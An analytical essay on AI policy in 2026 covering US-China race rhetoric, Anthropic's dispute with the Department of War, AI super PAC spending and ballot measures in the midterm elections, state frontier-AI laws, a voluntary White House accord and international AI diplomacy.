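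On this evidence, American companies are right that China is a serious competitor. They have much less support for the claim that both countries are pursuing the same goal and that whoever reaches it first will win permanently. A lobbyist can easily move from the first claim to the second, and arguments against safety rules rely mostly on the second. If the contest is mainly about adoption, it will last for decades, and a few months of safety testing would matter much less.

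### Lower standards on both sides

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that claims about an AI race can leave every country less safe. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. If two governments each weaken their rules because they fear the other will, neither gains a lasting advantage and both face more dangerous technology. He calls this result "mutually assured deregulation".

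The Regulation Sacrifice depends on three assumptions, and Abiri disputes all of them:

- **Extra speed produces a lasting lead.** He replies that AI capabilities spread so fast that a lead disappears within months.
- **Safety rules slow innovation a great deal.** He replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He also cites a review of environmental regulation that found its effects on competitiveness were generally small.
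- **A faster country is a safer one.** He replies that weak rules make it easier for hostile groups to get tools for propaganda, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and more likely that somebody will deploy a system nobody can control.

His first reply is weaker than it looks, because a lead of a few months could become much more valuable than it was in 2025 if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic states in its share prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The rapid spread of AI also supports the companies' claim that China is close behind.

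Evidence from environmental regulation is a reasonable guide for most current AI safety proposals, which require only testing, reporting or published plans. It is a weaker guide for rules that might stop a company from releasing its best model, because a pollution standard usually just adds a cost to each car or power station.

Abiri's third reply seems the strongest, because some dangers do not depend on which country is ahead. A terrorist could use an American model as easily as a Chinese one to help design a pathogen. But American rules would not stop anyone from using an unsafe Chinese model, so the reply supports rules in both countries more strongly than rules in only one.

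Whether race claims could tip two countries into racing depends on how much each trusts the other. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a country that holds back gets 10 if the other does too and 0 if not. A country that races gets 2 if the other holds back and 1 if not. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, it can expect 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from racing. Holding back is therefore better as long as *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

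With those numbers, lobbyists would have to destroy nearly all trust before racing made sense, but they can also make victory look more valuable. If a country that raced alone expected to score 8 instead of 2, it would hold back only if *q* were above 1/3. Race framing tends to do both, since it portrays the other side as unwilling to stop and the prize as permanent dominance. *Yellow Techno-Peril* adds that the rhetoric often presents China and the United States as opposed civilisations and revives older Western fears of Chinese domination. Someone who saw China that way would put *q* close to zero.

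There is stronger evidence that standards have fallen in the United States than in China. David Sacks defended Trump's cancellation of Biden's safety reporting rules by saying that they had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would impose similar ones. But American Affairs reports that China requires AI companies to register proprietary data and sometimes to have ethics committees oversee their algorithms. Many of these rules serve the government's own purposes rather than prevent catastrophes, but they contradict the claim that American companies face an unregulated opponent.

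The race argument may also weaken the position of people in China who want stricter rules. When the United States released its AI Action Plan during a 2025 conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line made it harder to argue for safety measures in China.

### Companies and parties

If companies with different views of AI align themselves with different parties, policy could swing each time power changes hands. Some of this has already happened. Several people who designed the Biden administration's chip controls had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, and held a view of AGI close to Anthropic's.

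The Trump administration took its advisers from a different group. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior official, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Vice President JD Vance once worked for an investment firm owned by Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir who gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Under these officials, the government loosened the chip controls.

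Both administrations said their policies were needed to beat China, but the policy still changed when the other party took office. A company that wants stable rules therefore cannot rely on the parties' agreement that China must be beaten.

These ties show which companies had access to officials, but not that executives increasingly choose colleagues from their own party, which is what researchers usually mean by partisan sorting in business. Some companies also try to stay on good terms with whoever is in power. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. Donations of that size to an incoming president look more like a precaution than a sign of loyalty. AI companies and their investors have since put much larger sums into super PACs.

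### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company can lose a great deal by publicly disagreeing with a government. In 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over how the armed forces could use its Claude models.

Federal judge Rita Lin described the background in a March 2026 order, published in full as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War did not object to these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

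In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, except for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), it argued that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to drop its exceptions. He suggested that the government might use an emergency production law to force the company to supply Claude without them. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. The label lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems to prevent sabotage,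 and the department had never applied it to an American company.

Trump and Hegseth both used populist language to attack Anthropic for keeping its own restrictions. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth contrasted the American people with "unelected tech executives" who wanted a veto over military decisions.

The department also had a practical argument that did not depend on populism. Armed forces do not usually let suppliers decide how they use equipment, and a commander may not want to discover during an operation that a contract forbids something. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, complained that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time to request an exception. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but she objected to punishing the company more widely for criticising the government in public.

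The courts have not settled the dispute, partly because the department used two different laws. Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic in August, finding "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. The August ruling stayed in force, and by late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the September case.

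### What the dispute cost

Before the dispute, Anthropic expected its yearly public-sector revenue to reach several hundred million dollars in 2026 and billions within five years. According to the evidence in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the Treasury and other agencies stopped using Claude, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. Within days, customers had delayed deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars. One partner with a contract worth millions a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

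Anthropic's finance chief estimated that the company could lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, depending on how customers interpreted the government's measures. Anthropic presented the estimate while trying to persuade a judge that it needed urgent help, although the government did not dispute that the company would be unable to recover its losses. Lin suspended the measures soon afterwards, so the estimate is of what Anthropic might have lost without her order.

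By October, Anthropic's prospectus still said only that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard. Companies selling shares have a legal reason to list every serious risk, so the wording doesn't show how much revenue Anthropic had lost. The company went public in November despite the dispute, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Some customers may have preferred a company that stood by its limits, but nobody has published figures on this.

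The government had other suppliers, so it could punish Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that many of these suppliers had never raised such concerns. This is a collective action problem among companies. If every major developer had insisted on the same two exceptions, the department would have had to accept them, build its own models or do without. A company that insists alone loses the contract, and the armed forces may still get a system without those limits.

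The punishment may have deterred other companies from trying. Employees of several AI companies told Lin's court that the punishment risked discouraging professional debate about catastrophic misuse. A company with billions in commercial revenue can survive losing its government contracts, but a small one that sells mostly to the armed forces might not.

### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI companies always cite the race with China to argue for going faster, particularly as Anthropic was about to sell shares to investors who wanted it to grow. Nolan reports that Amodei has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

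A company gives up less by calling for everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company can sincerely want a joint pause and still develop as fast as it can until one begins. A pause could also benefit a company that is ahead by making it harder for others to catch up. Anthropic's call would be stronger evidence of restraint if the company accepted terms that hurt it more than its competitors, such as delaying a finished model while others released theirs.

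Amodei's position is at least consistent with his support for chip controls, because if the controls keep Chinese developers well behind, American companies can slow down to work on safety and still stay ahead. Nvidia's customers in China would see the same policy as an attempt to hold their country back, and a government that felt the same way might be less willing to join a pause. Within the United States, companies may also need governments to act first, since competition law can make it risky for rivals to agree to delay their products.

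## AI in US elections and legislation

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, many candidates from both parties attacked the AI industry, mostly over data centres, while AI companies were warning Washington about China. Some of the strictest proposals came from populists, and few of those proposals involved other countries.

### The camps

Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, divides American AI politics into six camps. Four of them played a visible part in the midterms:

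| Camp | View of AI | Main donors |
|---|---|---|
| **Tech Right** | AI will bring abundance, and regulation protects established companies and helps China | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna |
| **AI Safety** | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so its developers need binding rules | Anthropic and some of its staff |
| **AI Populists** (left) | The main problem is who controls AI | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors |
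| **MAGA Populists** (right) | Big technology companies and their data centres are a threat | None |

The other two are an AI Ethics camp, which has influence but does not spend on elections, and the Pragmatists, who mostly work on the text of bills.

Populists of the left and right have begun to appear at the same events. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, both attended the "Pro-Human Assembly", a conference on AI risks held by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, won repeated applause there. He told the audience, "We ban AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control." He and Sanders were about to introduce a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, a measure that goes well beyond the audits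 and reporting that most AI safety bills require.

The people at the conference agreed more about their opponents than about what to do. Janssen thought the speeches by members of Congress showed how divided they were over regulation, and could not tell what action would follow.

Right-wing populists also disagree with one another. Trump supports data centres and wrote in August that communities should refuse them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". A voter who admires Trump but distrusts technology billionaires has reasons both to support and to oppose data centres. A politician's populism is therefore not enough to predict their position on AI.

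### Where the parties differ

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour), using votes and public statements. The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy, but not on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Polls of voters also show smaller party differences on safety rules than on some other AI questions.

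Even on data centres, a politician's position depended partly on who was in office. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) gives three examples from campaigns for governor:

- In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa said that the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had made the state the "wild west of data centers". Abbott had once boasted of its AI industry, but he began to call for limits on data centres in rural areas.
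- In Pennsylvania, the Republican Stacy Garrity accused the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. Shapiro had sought their investment for years, but he then imposed new restrictions.
- In Wisconsin, the Republican Tom Tiffany, a close ally of Trump, ran advertisements against "data center David Crowley", his Democratic opponent.

These cases support part of the claim that divisive messages change policy, but here policy moved towards stricter rules. Abbott and Shapiro might have changed course anyway as electricity bills rose, but both did so after an opponent attacked them.

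Many of the messages were both populist and zero-sum. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown told voters that Senator Jon Husted had given away $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires". This kind of argument is partly true, since a state that gives a data centre a tax break has less money for other things. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost nearly $3.3 billion. But an argument about who pays for a data centre has little to do with whether the AI trained there is safe.

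The party gap on data centres may also have been narrower a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Josh Hawley and some other Republicans were worried about electricity prices even though the Trump administration wanted faster construction. The party gap on safety rules could also widen if party leaders took opposing sides, as happened with the Iran deal and the WHO.

### The fight over state laws

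Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has divided Republicans more than Democrats. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill, with no Democratic votes. In the Senate, Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a compromise, but Blackburn abandoned it within a day, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

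On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Thom Tillis, a Republican, cast the only vote to keep it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The margin exaggerates how far senators agreed, because the moratorium's supporters had little to gain from defending it once it was certain to lose.

Trump then tried to achieve the same result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has since opposed every federal attempt at preemption. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state's laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

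In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would preempt state rules and add some protection for children. Maria Cantwell, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, broke with her party by saying she was open to negotiation.

The White House also pressured state politicians from its own party. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House urged Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia then campaigned for the state Senate by attacking AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, and promised to continue working on AI there. A Republican could thus use populist language against the policy of a populist Republican president. In Texas, the Republican state senator Angela Paxton also defended states' right to pass AI laws.

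The most serious attempt at a compromise came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required the largest developers to undergo an audit every six months. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

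Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with support from Trahan and others. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the developer's size, including independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. National standards would replace what the bill's sponsors call a patchwork of state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House.

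People who want the same safety rules can still disagree about these bills. A strong federal law would cover all 50 states, so it might be better than strong laws in three of them. A weak federal law that cancelled the state laws would be worse than no federal law. Supporters of safety rules therefore have to judge how strong the final federal rules will be, and whether Congress would update them as AI improves.

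### What the states passed meanwhile

While Congress argued, three large states passed laws on the most advanced AI. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those about audits come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
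| **New York, RAISE Act** | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | January 2027 | Similar rules, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul weakened it in December 2025 to bring it closer to California's. Illinois went further in summer 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers.

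All three states have Democratic governors, which could make the laws look partisan, although some Republicans, such as Fiefia and Paxton, want similar powers for their own states. The laws also benefit other states. When a developer publishes a safety framework to comply with California's law, people in Ohio and Texas can read it too, even though their states haven't passed such a law. In this respect, state AI laws are a small version of a global public good. Three states have provided it even though others can free-ride, perhaps because their governors gain politically from acting and because few AI companies can afford to leave such large markets.

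### Super PAC spending

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election but may not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs accounted for most AI-related election spending in 2026. Leading the Future, which is part of the Tech Right, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has major support from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one branch for Democrats and another for Republicans.

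Gage uses election filings collected by Transformer, which show that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million up to 6 November. Groups that favoured light regulation spent $27.9 million, while AI Safety and AI Populist groups together spent $44.4 million. Opponents of strict rules were outspent partly by another AI company, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to a non-profit in the Public First network. Stricter rules could benefit Anthropic if they burden its competitors more.

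Other counts are slightly higher. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of $79 million, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports $250 million for the cryptocurrency and AI industries together and $170 million for cryptocurrency alone, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The two trackers may differ because they count different groups as AI super PACs. Final reports on the election were not due until 3 December.

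Some of the money is also hard to trace in the filings. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal election records and race ratings. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises that analysis, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

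Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42% of it on a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

Bores's defeat is weak evidence that the industry punished him for regulating it, because his supporters spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reports that people had expected Lasher to win and that a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, had helped him. Bores said that the spending against him had drawn attention to AI. It may still have made other politicians more cautious, since few candidates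 want to face an $8 million opposition campaign, even if they might win.

Leading the Future did well in other primaries. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won and two had yet to face voters, according to CNBC. However, a group can achieve a high success rate by backing likely winners. White shows this with Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency super PAC network, which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

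### Why the results are hard to interpret

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. Estimates of that spending range from $3.2 million in Gage's filings to $4.8 million in press reports. Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the race.

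The results that Gage lists for the two networks, leaving out Leading the Future's other wins in safe seats, follow party lines more closely than positions on AI:

| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | Won: Jared Moskowitz | Lost: Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout |
| **Public First** | Won: Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | Lost: Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer. Won: Pete Ricketts |

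All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In one Florida district the two networks supported opposing candidates, and Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Singer, the Republican backed by the other network. If the networks judged the candidates correctly, voters who wanted stricter AI rules had reason to prefer Singer.

The AI Populists seemed to do even better. Two groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, spent against candidates they considered too close to the industry, and Gage counts 11 defeats from 11 attempts. Both groups opposed Husted, so the 11 defeats involved ten candidates. Nine were Republicans, many of whom might have lost anyway in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The swing against Republicans does not explain the defeat of the tenth, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one race is too few to prove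 that the spending worked.

If Republicans did eight points worse than expected across the country, and a Republican whom an AI Populist group attacked in advertisements did ten points worse, the advertisements would account for at most the extra two points. A stronger opponent, an unpopular local data centre or other campaigns' advertising could also explain those two points. Groups also often target candidates who already look weak. A better estimate would compare many similar districts with and without the advertisements, but nobody has yet published one for 2026.

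Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on messages against data centres, nearly twice the total for AI super PACs on both sides. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found anti-technology or anti-data-centre advertisements by Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor. If hostility to AI won votes, these campaigns may have contributed more to that than any super PAC did.

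Newsweek also found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had pro-AI records. It does not give the share among Republicans who kept their seats. Unless that share was lower, the finding does not suggest that voters punished pro-AI records.

### Votes on data centres

Local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think, because people were voting on data centres rather than choosing between parties. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites reports of 41 measures to restrict construction in ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry lost 40 and won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

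Voters in Edgewater, Florida, added a ban on data centres to the city's charter, while voters in Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large developers seeking tax breaks. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were concerned about electricity prices, land use and local control.

These places are probably more hostile to data centres than the country as a whole, since residents usually organise a vote only where a project has already caused trouble. But in a national Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their own community. They might be less opposed to one in another state, where they could use the AI without living near the building.

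Local bans can also move the problem elsewhere, because a developer refused a data centre in one town can try the next, or go abroad if the whole country refuses. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. A delay on that scale might slow AI development, but no town voted on whether AI developers should test their models or share safety information with China.

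### Did AI decide votes?

Gage, citing Politico, reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This figure may overstate the importance of these issues because voters could name several major factors. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the 56% could include people worried only about their electricity bills. The answers do not show which way the issue swayed voters.

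Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes, except in ballot measures and certain local races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* says Democrats won at least partly by using voters' anxiety about technology. Both could be right if AI strengthened voters' existing complaints about prices and corruption. Democrats linked data centres to both issues, so it is hard to tell how much AI added.

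Politicians will act on what they believe happened, whatever the true effect. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters supported AI safeguards and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, wrote the companion essay, *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*. Only the Republican title mentions a race, and neither title suggests leaving the industry alone.

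### The next Congress

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act within months, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and a narrower override of state laws. He writes for Transformer, whose main funder works on catastrophic risks, so its readers may also be hoping for this outcome.

Democrats could get enough votes to pass the bill, but this is not guaranteed. The morning after the election, Hashim thought they might have 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members to override him. Hashim thinks the defeat might make Trump more willing to sign, and that AI companies may soften their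 opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president.

Democrats would also have to agree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, describe several groups in the party:

- Progressives close to Sanders want moratoria and protection for workers.
- Business-friendly Democrats prefer agreements in which data centres pay for local benefits.
- Others want to begin with rules that are already popular, such as reporting requirements or limits on addictive features for children.
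- Some have adopted the AI safety lobby's proposals for independent audits and restrictions on chip exports.

One party insider said that Democrats had no plan and were "just various tribes warring in the dark". Democratic oversight may come sooner than a law. In *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey joking that technology executives would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas.

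### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term without changing the legal definition.

On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for AI safety measures. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

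The accord is evidence that populist leaders sometimes support safety measures. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rules in 2025 and spent much of the next two years attacking state AI laws, but then asked for audits similar to those in Illinois. The accord may also ease a collective action problem among companies, since each has more reason to accept an auditor if its competitors do too.

However, compliance depends on the people in charge, as it does with a weak treaty. A company that missed the December deadline would break no law, and a later president could drop the accord. Trump could still punish a company in other ways, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. But that dispute was over limits Anthropic wanted to keep, so it gives companies a reason to please the government rather than to be careful. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, since companies must hire auditors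 a month before the standards for their controls are due.

The accord might make a binding law less likely if Republicans argue that companies are already doing enough. It could also help such a law pass, because companies that have already paid for audits have less reason to oppose a law that requires them.

### Rules at home without agreements abroad

Hostility to AI companies can produce domestic rules without making an international agreement more likely. Congress can require audits or limit data centres, but it cannot negotiate with China, and a treaty would need a willing president and the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Populists can also attack American AI billionaires, whom both left and right dislike, but to propose an agreement with China they would have to defend cooperation with a foreign rival.

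In March 2026 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the first major left-wing bill on AI, which would stop all new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and keep it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* points out that the bill did not discuss how to reach an international treaty. It relied on wider export controls to keep AI development from moving to countries with weaker rules, which Transformer considers a temporary solution at best.

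Transformer calls catastrophic risk "a very junior partner" in the movement against AI. Environmental groups and labour unions have more members and better lobbyists, so they are likely to get their way when priorities conflict. Sanders talked at length about existential risk when he presented the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez focused on harms such as deepfakes and electricity costs. This fits the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about jobs and children did much better than messages about extinction. But the Transformer article argues that a populist movement may be the only realistic way to draw attention to the largest risks.

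Sanders has gone further than most American politicians in treating AI as a danger shared with China, and in 2026 he drew criticism for appearing with Chinese scientists. The appearance did not commit the United States to anything, so the criticism suggests that even a small step towards cooperation can be politically risky. Critics had some reason for suspicion, since Chinese researchers cannot freely contradict their government. Criticism from opponents does not show that Sanders lost any support among voters.

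Proposals against Chinese AI carry less political risk. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) says the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop American alternatives.

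A government has good reason to be careful about foreign software in its power grid, but restricting that software would do little about shared dangers, such as someone using a Chinese model to help make a pathogen. To reduce that risk, Chinese developers would have to test their models before release, which the United States can encourage but not order.

Some people want both strict domestic rules and tougher competition with China. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* proposes government safety tests before companies deploy advanced models, wider sharing of AI's economic benefits, and the largest possible American lead over China. Democrats who have adopted the AI safety lobby's programme support both audits and chip export limits.

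Combining audits with export controls could appeal to both parties. The audits might later help the United States show that it was complying with an international agreement, but the export controls could make China less willing to join one.

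## International talks on AI and rival explanations for their limits

Congress and the states can regulate American AI companies on their own, but dangers that cross borders also require diplomacy. Since 2023, governments have held AI summits, voted on autonomous weapons at the United Nations and talked in private. These efforts have produced many voluntary promises but no binding limit on the most capable AI systems. A binding Council of Europe convention, which the Biden administration signed in 2024, protects human rights and democracy but does not restrict how powerful AI may become.

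The diplomatic record is a rough test of whether divisive politics has limited international talks on AI. The American presidency changed parties in January 2025, China has no competitive national elections, and some governments that few people would call populist have also refused to sign.

### The AI summits

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. It warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. Governments issued a separate statement, which China did not sign.

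The most prominent refusal came at the Paris summit in February 2025, when the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticised European rules for American technology companies. The British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

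Weak verification cannot explain these refusals, because the statement set no limits that a country could secretly break. Security competition does not explain them well either, since signing would not have slowed anyone's military or commercial work. Vance's objections fit both a populist dislike of international rules and the commercial interests of American companies. But Britain had a centre-left government, and its stated complaint was partly that the text did too little. Some critics suspected Britain of trying to please Trump, which it denied. If the critics were right, American politics affected the British decision indirectly.

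A year later, the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which consisted mainly of voluntary projects. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. That month the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, even though the panel can only write reports. The administration seems willing to endorse general statements as long as they give no role to an international body. Populists elsewhere also tend to dislike independent bodies.

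### Military AI

Governments have a much stronger security motive for refusing limits on weapons. In 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. More than 150 countries, including the United States, voted for it. Russia, Belarus and India voted against it, and China abstained. The United States supported a similar resolution in 2024 but joined Russia in opposing one in 2025.

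The American vote changed after the presidency changed hands, but American policy changed less. These resolutions only asked for reports and further talks. The Biden administration also opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons, arguing that the existing laws of war already covered them, and promoted a voluntary declaration instead. Talks on a treaty take place mainly under a UN weapons convention that works by consensus, so a single member can block an agreement.

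A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost the support of both the United States and China. Both endorsed a call to action at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed text. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit in February 2026 signed its declaration, and that neither the United States nor China did. Tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. The Dutch defence minister described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma.

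Weak verification makes this dilemma harder to escape. Two drones may look identical even if one needs a person's permission to fire and the other does not. An army could show inspectors a drone that needs permission and remove the requirement afterwards. Two governments would have trouble with this problem even if neither had populist rivals at home.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Both sides called them constructive, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the talks produced no joint statement or specific project. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

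Prospects for more talks looked poor in spring 2026, even though officials were already considering talks with China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was expected to lead them. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with Chinese scientists, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", as Transformer reports.

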